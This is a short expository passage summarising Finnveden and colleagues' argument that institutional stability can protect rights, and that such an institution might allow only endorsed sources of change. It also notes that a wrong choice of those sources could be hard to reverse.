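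Finnveden and colleagues think stability can sometimes be good, since it could protect basic rights or prevent someone from imposing worse values. They suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. Its founders would still have to decide which sources of change to allow, and a mistake could be very hard to reverse.
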